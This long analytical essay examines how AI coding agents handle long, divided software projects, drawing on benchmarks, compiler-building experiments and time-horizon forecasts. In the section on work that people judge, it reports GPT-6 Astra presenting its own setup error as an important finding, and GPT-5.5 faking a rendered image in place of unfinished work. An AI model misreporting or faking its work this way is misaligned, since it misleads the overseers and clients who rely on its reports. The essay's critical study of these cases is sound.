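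Ayende, a developer who maintains such systems, worries more that people who approve thousands of lines of AI-written code a day will soon stop understanding how the system fits together, and will then be unable to judge whether a change belongs in it. Naur calls this understanding the program's "theory", and the human planner may lose it even if the agents' notes are complete.

A planner can check whether the notes are good enough by re-creating Naur's compiler story on a small scale. A fresh agent gets only the code and the notes, and proposes a way to add a feature. The planner then reopens the session that built the relevant part and asks whether the proposal fits the design. If the reply is a simpler solution that uses something already in the program, the notes need improvement. The test takes an agent a few minutes and is most useful early, before many other pieces depend on the same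 design.

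## Joining the pieces into working software

An online shop can fail even when every piece passes its own tests, because each agent tests its piece against its own assumptions about the others. Suppose the catalogue supplies prices without sales tax, but the checkout is written for prices that include it. The catalogue's tests check for prices without tax and the checkout's tests use prices with tax, so both pass, but the finished shop charges customers too little.

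A mismatched interface like this is usually easy to repair once someone sees it. Duplicated code takes longer to notice. If two agents need to round prices and can't see each other's work, each writes its own function. The two functions agree until a later agent corrects one of them, and then the invoice and the screen show different totals.

An early design choice can also block a later feature. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches source code. At first the program only has to find text in Python files. Later it has to recognize structural patterns in the code and handle five more languages. An agent that wrote rules for Python directly into the search function would pass the first tests but then have to rewrite its code repeatedly.

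Agents can also inherit errors without detecting them. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote three unrelated files while fixing a bug in amaranth, a toolkit for designing digital hardware. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

### Predicted and observed success

A long project can fail even if joining the pieces causes no trouble, because errors multiply across pieces. To see whether anything else is going wrong, Peng and colleagues propose testing an agent on each piece separately, from a correct starting state, and multiplying the success rates. They compare this prediction with how often the same agent completes the whole task. Their measure, the horizon residual, is

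Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

where P_expected is the predicted success rate, P_observed is the actual one, and ln is the natural logarithm.

In their example, an agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it starts from correct code. The predicted success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes all four 41% of the time, the residual is zero and multiplied errors explain all the failures. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means the predicted rate is about four times the actual rate and multiplied errors don't explain the difference. A negative residual would mean that the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it noticed and repaired earlier mistakes.

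Because the measure is a logarithm, it can also be written as a sum with one term for each repair. If the terms were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the largest loss would be at the third repair, where the success rate had dropped from 80% to 44%. But the fault that caused the drop could have been introduced in the first repair and gone unnoticed until the third.

For the same reason, the residual alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The agent's earlier edits may have damaged the code, or past errors still visible in its history may be affecting its work. It may have lost track of the goal or stopped running tests. Any of these could produce the same factor of four. Telling them apart requires changing one thing at a time, for example by repairing the code but keeping the conversation.

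The prediction also depends on how the tester divides the task. A correct starting state can give away part of the solution, since the agent sees how a competent programmer designed the earlier parts. And valid work may not fit the next starting state if the agent solved the problem differently from the original programmers.

### Bugs fixed one after another

ChainSWE comes close to the comparison that Peng and colleagues want. Jin and colleagues collected 304 real bug reports from 54 Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains. Each chain has three to five bugs in overlapping code, in the order the original programmers fixed them. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the chains in two main ways. In one, the model started each bug from code that had the original programmers' correct fixes for all the earlier bugs. In the other, it started from code that had its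 own earlier changes.

The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from code with their own earlier changes. The later bugs weren't inherently harder, since GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs when it started each from correct code. When it built on its own changes, those rates were 63%, 41% and 28%.

In Jin and colleagues' runs with the simplest harness, the agents failed on a second or third bug 663 times. In 318 of those cases (48%), the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Some of these 318 failures are probably due to chance, since an agent that fixes a bug once may fail on another attempt.

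When such a failure could be traced to a single shared file, the agent had earlier changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In one project, the original programmers had changed five files to fix a bug, but the agent changed only the two the bug report mentioned. A later test depended on changes to the other three files.

The agent isn't always to blame for this. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with such inherited tests 32.4% of the time, compared with 1.4% for tests written by hand for a benchmark. In a divided project, the planner can tell the agent about supporting changes that a later piece will need.

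The damage in ChainSWE was mainly in the code, not in the conversation. The 36.5% is for agents that started each bug with a fresh conversation. Agents that kept the conversation from earlier bugs fixed almost the same share, 36.9%.

The results for whole chains look quite different from the results for single bugs. From correct code, agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains, and on their own changes they did so in 17.0%. The horizon residual is therefore only ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16. Combining these figures with the results for third bugs shows where the losses are:

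| Result, averaged over all models | From correct code | On the agent's own changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed every bug in the chain | 20% | 17% |
| Fixed the third bug but not every earlier one | about 45% | about 5% |
| Didn't fix the third bug | about 35% | about 78% |

Nearly all of the loss is in chains where the agent had already failed on an earlier bug. Part of this loss may come from the scoring. If the tests for the third bug also cover the first, an unfixed first bug counts as a failure twice. The agents in ChainSWE also had no planner to reject a failed repair and ask for another attempt. Having a planner do this for every piece should prevent most of the loss.

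The smaller loss, from 20% to 17%, remains when every repair has passed its own tests. It amounts to about 8% at each of the two handovers in a typical chain. In the earlier calculation for a 168-hour project, raising the loss at each boundary from 1% to 8% would increase the best piece size from about 12 hours to about 28, and the project would succeed less than half the time.

Eight percent is probably too high for a well-divided project. Jin and colleagues chose bugs that involve the same code, while a planner following Parnas's advice would try to keep the pieces apart. A difference of three percentage points is also too small to support a precise estimate.

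### Features added to a growing program

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested larger pieces of work. It divided the histories of seven open-source projects, in five programming languages, into 98 milestones, each a group of changes that together add one function. A milestone changes 570 lines on average. Each project has about 14 milestones, or roughly 8,000 changed lines, which is much closer to a month-long project than a chain of three bugs.

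An agent received the requirements for each milestone once it had submitted all the prerequisite milestones. It worked on the same copy of the program throughout. For comparison, agents also attempted each milestone separately, starting from the original programmers' code.

The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent made pass. Precision is the number of new tests it made pass, divided by that number plus the number of old tests it broke, with a small adjustment. A milestone has about 17 new tests and more than 6,000 old ones, so one careless edit can break enough old tests to lower the score sharply. If an agent makes all 17 new tests pass but breaks 34 old ones, its score is 51%.

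Agents scored about 80% or more on milestones they attempted separately, but the best score in the continuous runs was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% on separate milestones to 21.1% in the continuous run. No agent passed all the tests for more than 13.4% of milestones in the continuous runs.

The 80% and 38% figures can't be compared directly, so the gap between them doesn't prove that joining the work is very hard. If an agent completes 80% of milestones when it starts from correct code, and every milestone after a failed one also fails, its chances of completing each milestone in a chain of four are 80%, 64%, 51% and 41%, an average of 59%. In a chain of 14, the average is 27%, below the 38% that Opus 4.6 scored.

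Neither average is the right prediction for these projects, because their milestones branch instead of forming a single chain and the score gives credit for partial work. The right prediction would combine the separate results according to the dependencies in each project. Peng and colleagues note that Deng and colleagues haven't done this. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to multiplied errors, or whether the residual is positive.

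In the continuous runs, the programs deteriorated because agents kept breaking old functions and didn't repair them fast enough, even though they added new ones at a nearly steady rate. In the runs with Opus 4.6, about 57% of the failures came from ordinary logic errors, where the agent changed the right part of the program but changed it incorrectly.

The agents also typically needed about 17% fewer steps in the first half of a continuous run than when they attempted the same milestones separately, because they already knew the code. Late in the run they needed more steps, as they spent more time tracking down faults.

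How well agents do also depends heavily on the project. *SWE-Chain* (2026) had agents make successive upgrades to Python packages, each built on their own earlier work. They made 44.8% of the required behavior changes on average, but close to 70% on the easiest packages and less than 30% on some others. Program size explained only part of this variation. Agents did worse on the package manager poetry than on the larger testing tool pytest, because poetry's upgrades changed more code.

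### How the code changes as agents extend it

In both ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, agents started from programs that people had designed. In SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues, they started from nothing, so they had to build on their own designs. The benchmark has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a fresh agent gets the existing code and a description of what the program should do next. It doesn't see the tests or learn what will come later, and nobody prescribes the program's internal design.

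Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of deterioration, erosion and verbosity. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that is in overcomplicated functions, meaning those with a cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of separate paths through the function) of more than ten. To calculate this share, they weight each function by its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its length in lines. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded.

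Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model wrote a nearly identical block of code for each of seven options instead of one function for all of them.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects written by humans. On average, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, but much more slowly than in the agents' code. This difference in speed is hard to interpret because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project's history may be tiny.

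No agent solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best in the original study, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, including the tests from earlier checkpoints. Newer models have hardly improved on this. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the same problems, GPT-6 Astra has the highest rate at 16.3%, or 32 of 196 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Astra's code is now less verbose than the average human project (0.16 against 0.19) but still more eroded (0.56 against 0.34).

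These low rates come mainly from failures on each checkpoint's new tests, rather than from the difficulty of joining the pieces. Astra passed all the new tests at only 31.6% of checkpoints, though it passed the tests of the main functions at 69.4%. The hidden tests include special cases that the description doesn't mention, and agents often fail to guess them. A planner would prevent some of these failures by writing those cases into the instructions.

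### Whether maintainers would accept the work

A change can pass every test and still be unsuitable for a project. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from open-source software. METR's staff reviewed some of its solutions by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work.

METR published a larger review, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, in March 2026. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, along with 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness and still found that maintainers would reject about half of the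 models' changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't meet the project's standards for code quality. The last two are problems with joining the pieces, since the change completes its task but doesn't fit the program around it.

The rejected changes were first attempts, and the models had no chance to respond to the reviews as a human programmer would. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR's *Notes*, a list that runs to November 2026, contains no later review of this kind. On the other hand, the human solutions to these tasks changed only about 17 lines on average. Those in the 2025 review changed more than 500, which is closer to the work in an eight-hour piece.

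According to Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, the 50% horizon in METR's data falls from 50 minutes to eight if a maintainer has to approve the result. If the same ratio applied to today's leading agents, a 40-hour horizon would shrink to about six and a half hours. The ratio may well have changed since, but a planner who needs maintainable code should probably choose smaller pieces than the test results suggest, or allow time for revisions.

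### Making the pieces fit

The most direct remedy is to test the pieces together. In the online shop, the test would add a product to the catalogue, buy it through the checkout and check that the invoice shows the right total. The planner should write the test before the agents start on either piece, so that neither agent's assumptions influence it.

Suppose such tests catch nine out of ten mismatches in the example of 21 eight-hour pieces with a 1% loss at each boundary, and agents repair those. The project's chance of success then rises from 78% to about 94%.

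That is only a calculation, since ChainSWE, SWE-Milestone and SlopCodeBench didn't vary the amount of testing between pieces. The nearest evidence is a pattern in SWE-Milestone, where agents that kept editing the same files without running tests got the worst results. But Gemini 3.1 Pro ran tests more than most and also scored poorly, so more testing isn't always better.

Early integration makes faults easier to find. If agents join 21 finished pieces on the last day and the invoice is wrong, any of 210 pairs of pieces could be responsible. If they add each piece as soon as it is ready and rerun all the tests, the newest piece is probably involved, which leaves at most 20 pairs. The planner can also have agents build a simple version of the whole shop in the first few days, with one product and one way to pay. They would then find a wrong assumption about tax before much code depended on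 it.

Duplicated code and poor structure need a different remedy, because the tests still pass. The simplest is to ask for better code, which Orlanski and colleagues tried with three OpenAI models. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another required a written plan first. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for human projects.

But the code, though better at the start, usually still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Both prompts also raised costs, by about 12% on average, and neither helped the agents pass more tests. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at 9.2% of checkpoints with the list of bad habits, down from 14.8% without it. Cleaner code may help only in projects longer than these, which had three to eight checkpoints, but the test results so far contain no evidence of a benefit.

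A planner can also devote whole pieces to restructuring, in which an agent improves the existing code without adding features. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test this. The existing tests can check such a piece well, because the program should behave exactly as before. The planner should specify the new structure, since the agents in CodeTaste were much better at carrying out a restructuring than at finding one.

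The best time to reorganize the search function is just before work starts on several pieces that will depend on the new structure, because no other agent can safely edit the function while one is reorganizing it. The planner of a month-long project often knows what those pieces are, whereas the agents in SlopCodeBench couldn't see later checkpoints. In the code-search example, a planner who knows that five more languages are coming can have an agent separate the rules for Python from the rest of the program before anyone starts on JavaScript.

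## Checking the whole projects that agents have built

No agent has solved a SlopCodeBench problem from start to finish, but in other projects agents have written working compilers and rebuilt programs of tens of thousands of lines. These finished projects are the most direct evidence on whether dividing a project into short tasks works. However, a single agent did all the work in some of them, and in nearly all of them the agents could compare their work with something that already existed.

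### Programs rebuilt by a single agent

The research organization Epoch AI developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR and released it in June 2026. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs, such as a compression tool or an interpreter, without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original that it can run but not read, so it can try any input and see what the program does.

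The agent solves a task only if its program's output is identical to the original's on every test. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent never sees about a third of them, so it can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. It has no internet access, and scoring happens in a separate environment without the original program, so its code can't call the original either.

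One of the programs is gotree, a tool for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it, a range that includes the 167 hours of a month-long project. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, though it didn't quite solve the task. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one for a rarely used command that edits dates. On one of the largest tasks in the benchmark, a single run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

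One agent did the work in each of these runs. Epoch AI's simple harness has no planner and relies on compaction when the context window fills up. The gotree result therefore suggests that some projects of this size don't need a planner, but it doesn't show that a planner can divide a month-long project among agents.

The program's structure may have helped by letting a single agent work through what was in effect a list of short tasks. If 2 to 17 weeks of work were spread evenly over 40 commands, each command would take a person 2 to 17 hours. The agent could compare each command with the original as soon as it was finished. It still had to design the parts that the commands share, since it couldn't see how the original programmers had designed them.

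In his newsletter *Import AI 466*, Clark quotes the results for the whole benchmark. At least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and the best run on each of four others passed more than 99% of the tests. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. They also did badly on a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

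Those counts include any program that some model rebuilt at least once. The best single model at launch, Opus 4.7, had a solve rate of 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. On the current leaderboard, which leaves out the smallest programs, each model gets three attempts at 15 programs in two programming languages, with up to seven days per attempt. Epoch AI warns that these scores aren't comparable with the original study's and says the benchmark is not yet fully solved.

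Most models have probably seen the original code in training, because the programs are open source. Epoch AI looked for signs that models had memorized particular programs. Agents rebuilt several programs for which it found no such signs, and failed on some for which it did. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the successes, but it may have contributed to them.

### Sixteen agents and the Linux kernel

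Anthropic's C compiler is a better test of whether a large project can be divided into short tasks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. If all 16 agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted about 2.7 hours.

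Each agent chose its own tasks, without a planner to assign them. It created a file to claim a task and merged its changes into the shared code when it was done. At first, hundreds of tests were failing, so every agent could take a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program to compile, such as SQLite or Redis.

This stopped working when the agents reached the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They now had one pass-or-fail test of the whole kernel instead of hundreds of small tests. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one.

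Carlini split the task by using GCC, an established C compiler that he could assume was correct. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, the test program switched some of the new compiler's files to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the fault's location. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

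For example, if one file out of 4,096 causes a failure, compiling half of the remaining candidates with GCC each time will find it in 12 builds. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, although it handled each correctly on its own. Finding those pairs took a further search.

So a task that looks impossible to divide may only lack a way to test its parts. But Carlini's solution depended on having a finished program that did the same job. Someone building a new kind of database engine can't replace half of its files with working ones from elsewhere. They could have agents write a slow, simple version of each part first and use that as the replacement. This would add work, and it wouldn't help if both versions were based on the same misunderstanding.

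Carlini also spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback the agents got from them. Late in the project, agents kept breaking old functions as they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block changes that broke existing code. He gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicated code or criticizing the program's structure.

The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, and many other programs, but it has serious limits. To start on an x86 computer, Linux needs some 16-bit code, which can take up at most 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it calls GCC for that step. Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a program the computer can run, were still unreliable. Even with all its optimizations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with optimizations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these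 problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs often broke something else.

Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by Chris Lattner, known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang. Lattner considered the compiler "a competent textbook implementation", the sort a strong undergraduate team might write. That is impressive for two weeks of unattended work, but far from a compiler that anyone would choose over GCC.

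### A permanent project with short-lived agents

*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes Genesis, a harness that used several layers of AI planners to build another C compiler. Each manager agent is responsible for one directory of the project. It divides its goal, starts an agent for each subdirectory involved, and reviews the results. Those agents can divide their own work in the same way, and in the compiler project the division went five levels deep.

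Each agent works on a private copy of the project and can read all of it, but can change only its own directory. Its changes enter the project if they pass the tests and the manager accepts them. The harness then discards the agent's conversation. The next agent to work in that directory starts from the accepted code, the tests and a file of notes on how this part fits with the others.

In about 123 hours, 1,019 agent sessions produced 248,989 lines of code and other text for $44.38. Each session cost about four cents, compared with about $10 in Carlini's project. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a planner doesn't necessarily need the best available model for every piece. About 92% of the sessions contributed changes that remained in the project's history at the end.

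The finished compiler passed all 220 cases in one standard test suite and 32 of 36 in another. Huang and colleagues also used 100 randomly generated C programs to test whether repairs lasted. At an early check, 61 compiled and ran correctly. Repairs raised this to 93, and all 93 still worked after a later revision. The other seven also timed out with an established compiler.

It isn't clear which of the two compilers is better. Carlini's can build the Linux kernel, while the largest programs in the Genesis tests, such as SQLite, were far smaller. Comparing the compilers' line counts doesn't show which is better either, since the longer one may just contain more duplication.

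A second experiment tested whether new agents could take over an existing project, which Naur thought programmers couldn't do properly from documents alone. Agents running on another model, GLM 5.2, had written a compiler. Two groups of new agents, one running on GLM 5.2 and the other on DeepSeek V4 Flash, continued from its code, notes and tests, without the earlier conversations. Both groups extended the compiler, but the evidence of their success is that tests passed. In Naur's example, a compiler's structure became ineffective over about ten years, and no experiment with agents has run for nearly that long.

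The test results also need careful reading. The DeepSeek group finished with a perfect score on one suite of 1,820 cases, but the suite started with 1,870. The project excluded 50 cases for several reasons, including features that the compiler didn't support. Some changes to the tests were clearly justified, because an audit found that 190 of 275 early failures came from how the test script read the expected output, not from the compiler.

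In a third project, Genesis translated 13 modules of MESA, a program that astronomers use to simulate stars, into another programming language. The original modules had about 139,000 lines. The work took 33 hours and cost $10.64, and the new version's results on six calculations differed from the original's by at most about three parts in a billion.

Each of these experiments was a single run with no comparison group. They show that more than a thousand short sessions can produce a working compiler, but not that a single long session would have done worse. Huang and colleagues plan to compare layered planning with a flat team, and fresh sessions with continuous ones.

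### How much the arrangement contributes

*Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on smaller projects. Its harness has the same model play three roles in a repeating loop. A planner picks one small improvement and describes how to tell whether it works. A developer makes the change. A tester, which can run the program but not edit it, reports what works and what doesn't, and the planner uses the report to choose the next improvement.

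After three loops, scores were on average 52% higher than when the same agents worked in their usual way. But the agents usually made only one pass through the task, compared with three in the new harness. For one benchmark, which asks agents to build playable games, Yan and colleagues also tested simply telling the agent to keep improving its work. The scores are for GPT-5.5, out of 100.

| Passes or loops | Agent told to keep improving | Planner, developer and tester |
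|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 59.7 |
| 2 | 55.0 | 64.8 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 71.5 |

The extra passes added about nine of the 22 points between the lowest and highest scores, and the new arrangement added the other 13. Three loops used about a third more text than three ordinary passes, but that isn't the main reason they scored higher, because two loops also did better than three ordinary passes while using less text.

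Yan and colleagues then removed parts of the harness one at a time. The score after three loops fell by about eight points when the planner had to keep its first plan, and by six when it could revise the plan but couldn't see the test results. It fell by eight when the developer had to start each loop from an empty folder. This supports having an AI planner specify a few pieces at a time and adjust the plan as results come in.

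The arrangement helped GPT-5.5 least on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run, much as in MirrorCode. The share of hidden tests it passed rose only from 60.4% to 66.5%, mostly in the first loop. This may be because an agent that can compare its work with the original has less need for a separate tester. Two weaker models gained 12 and 17 percentage points on the same benchmark.

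These projects are also much smaller than a compiler. Three loops on one game used about 8.4 million tokens, the short units of text that models process, while Carlini's agents used more than two billion. The project in the study that comes closest to a long one is *Fusepoint*, a shooting game with a single five-minute mission. GPT-5.6 Sol built it over several days and 70 loops. People supplied a description of the game and restored the network connection when it failed, but otherwise didn't intervene. Without a comparison run, it is unclear how far one agent would have got on its own.

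### Exact specifications and reference checks

The larger projects differ in how they organized the work, but they have similar specifications and checks.

| Project | Who divided the work | What defined the result | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | The agent itself | Documentation and the running original | The original's output |
| Carlini's compiler | The agents, with Carlini's help on the kernel | The C language and compatibility with GCC | Test suites, existing programs and GCC |
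| Genesis compiler | AI managers, in two phases that people started | The C language and compatibility with Clang | Test suites and existing programs |
| MESA modules | AI managers | The original code | The original's numerical results |
| *Fusepoint* | An AI planner | A requirements document | A tester agent |

Every project except the game had a detailed specification before work began, and a reference check that the agents could use to test automatically whether they had met it. Even Cursor's web browser followed published standards. Nobody had to decide what a C compiler should do, for example, or find out whether customers wanted one.

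This fits Greenblatt's argument that agents do best on software work that is easy and cheap to verify and doesn't need many new ideas. When checks are easy to run, an agent can find its own mistakes and keep trying until the software works. If the work needs no new ideas, one of the approaches the model already knows will probably succeed eventually. Compilers meet both conditions, since programmers have written and documented them for decades.

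METR has suggested two possible reasons why agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own tasks. MirrorCode's specifications are precise and easy to check against, and AI companies may already be training their models on similar work. If precise checks explain the difference, a planner can make an ordinary project easier for agents by writing better specifications and tests. If the difference comes mostly from training, good tests will help much less on unfamiliar kinds of software.

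METR's data doesn't settle the question. One analysis used GPT-5.4 to rate each of METR's tasks on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score and whether the task needed new ideas. It then tested whether four models did better or worse on tasks with each feature than the tasks' length would predict. The effects were small and uncertain. Only one feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on just one of three measures.

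This is weak evidence against Greenblatt's argument. All of METR's tasks in the analysis had automatic scorers, so comparing them can't show much about work that only people can judge.

A reference check can also miss faults outside what it measures. Genesis built a program that draws three-dimensional graphics according to WebGL, a standard for web browsers, and it passed 2,017 of the 2,019 pages in the official tests. But when Huang and colleagues compared its pictures of complete scenes with the correct ones, only 16 of 38 scenes from one graphics library and 13 of 16 from another were close enough to pass. An agent that saw only the official tests would have had little reason to keep working.

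### Work that people judge

Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own staff's work, which has no automatic check. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each model attempted each task once, without human help.

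In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October round, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. That still fails Epoch AI's standard, because an employee who handed in such work would have to revise it. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two in the title, and again none met the standard for employees.

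The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in the setup. An AI planner that misread a failed task in the same way could misdirect the whole project.

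The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. Human judges compare the agent's result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 it was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

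These tasks are mostly much shorter than a month. In the study that introduced the index, the professionals' work took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29 hours. Drafting a short article or designing a chart, as in Epoch AI's test, would rarely take a person more than a few days. If a task's difficulty for agents depended mainly on how long it takes a person, the leading agents' 40-hour horizon would cover most of this work.

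In the July results, success didn't fall as the projects got longer, and may even have risen slightly. Cutting such a project into smaller pieces therefore wouldn't necessarily make the pieces easier. An agent that can't tell a clear chart from a cluttered one will have the same problem with a two-hour piece as with a two-week project. But many of the freelance projects involve pictures, sound or three-dimensional models, so these results are weaker evidence about ordinary programming. The Center for AI Safety notes that the time a person needs for a task predicts its difficulty reasonably well in coding.

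The same work shows how hard it would be for an AI planner to accept or reject pieces without a reference check. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that opened the project files and inspected them as a client would. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%, so humans rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and the actual three-dimensional model was crude and unfinished.

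These figures mean the judge wrongly accepted at least one bad project in eight. That is slightly worse than the check in the earlier 21-piece example, which missed one failure in ten. But agents in that example got 87% of the pieces right, so most accepted pieces were sound. When agents fail at most pieces, a check of similar quality accepts more bad work than good.

The rapid rise from 2.5% to 41.3% suggests that this difficulty may not last. An imperfect judge also becomes more useful as agents improve, because there are fewer bad results for it to miss. For now, though, a compiler that passes its tests is poor evidence that agents could build an online shop that customers like using.

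### Judging a claim that agents built a project

When a company or research group announces that agents have built a large piece of software, these questions help to establish what it has demonstrated:

- **Who divided the work?** If one agent did everything, the result is evidence about that agent's own ability to handle a long project. If a person found the way to split the hardest part, as Carlini did with the kernel, an AI planner might not have found it.
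- **What checked the result, and who chose the tests?** The strongest evidence comes from tests that the agents never saw and couldn't change. If the number of tests fell during the project, someone should explain why. It is also worth trying the software on something the tests don't cover, such as a complete scene instead of a single graphics command.
- **How much did people help?** The time spent on the specification, the tests and the harness counts as help, even if nobody touched the code. So does restarting the agents after they got stuck. The number of failed attempts matters too, because one success in 20 runs is a very different result from one success in one run.
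- **Did something similar already exist?** Agents that rebuild a known program can compare their work with it and may remember parts of its code. A new product offers neither advantage.
- **Can anyone maintain it?** Passing tests isn't enough, since maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass. A practical test is to ask for a feature that the original specification didn't mention and give the job to a fresh agent or an outside programmer. If the feature takes much longer than it should, or old functions stop working, the project isn't really finished.

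## Estimating when division would automate software work

If a planner can divide a month-long project into pieces that agents already handle, agents could take on such projects now. If not, someone who wants a whole project from an agent has to wait until a single agent can carry it, and the growth of the time horizon gives a rough date for that. When a horizon of h hours doubles every D months, it reaches L hours after

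D × log₂(L/h)

months. The leading agents' 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. The table also shows a doubling time of seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to early 2025. It counts a person-year as 2,000 working hours and assumes that 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

| Length of task | 50% success, 3.6-month doubling | 80% success, 3.6-month doubling | 50% success, seven-month doubling | 80% success, seven-month doubling |
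|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 4 months | 11–13 months | 7 months | 21–25 months |
| 167 hours (one month) | 7 months | 15–17 months | 14 months | 28–33 months |
| 2,000 hours (one person-year) | 20 months | 28–30 months | 40 months | 54–58 months |
| 200,000 hours (100 person-years) | 44 months | 51–54 months | 86 months | 100–104 months |

Counting from late November 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work in about July 2027 at the faster pace and February 2028 at the slower one. It would reach 100 person-years in mid-2030 or early 2034.

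The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, links it to reinforcement learning, in which models practice tasks and get rewarded for success. This training used little computing power at first, so AI companies could increase it much faster than their total computing power, but only until it took up a large share of that total. The essay predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. If the slowdown comes at the end of 2027, the horizon will be about 500 hours by then and will reach 100 person-years around the start of 2033.

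A 50% success rate is also far from reliable. A customer who ordered ten month-long projects would get about five failures, and might need weeks to find out which ones. Waiting for an 80% success rate adds seven to nine months at the faster pace and 14 to 18 at the slower one. The real wait could be longer. In February, readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their older, slower trend, although the 50% horizon had just jumped.

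Errors in the starting horizon matter less, unless they are very large. If the true horizon is 2.3 times longer or shorter than 40 hours, every date at the faster pace moves by about four months. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would make the dates one or two months earlier.

Naam's figures from inside OpenAI would change the estimate much more. If agents' 80% horizon on the company's own work is 16 minutes, it must double more than eight times to reach 80 hours, which would take about 30 months at the faster pace instead of 11 to 13. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend from June to October, so even 30 months may be too short.

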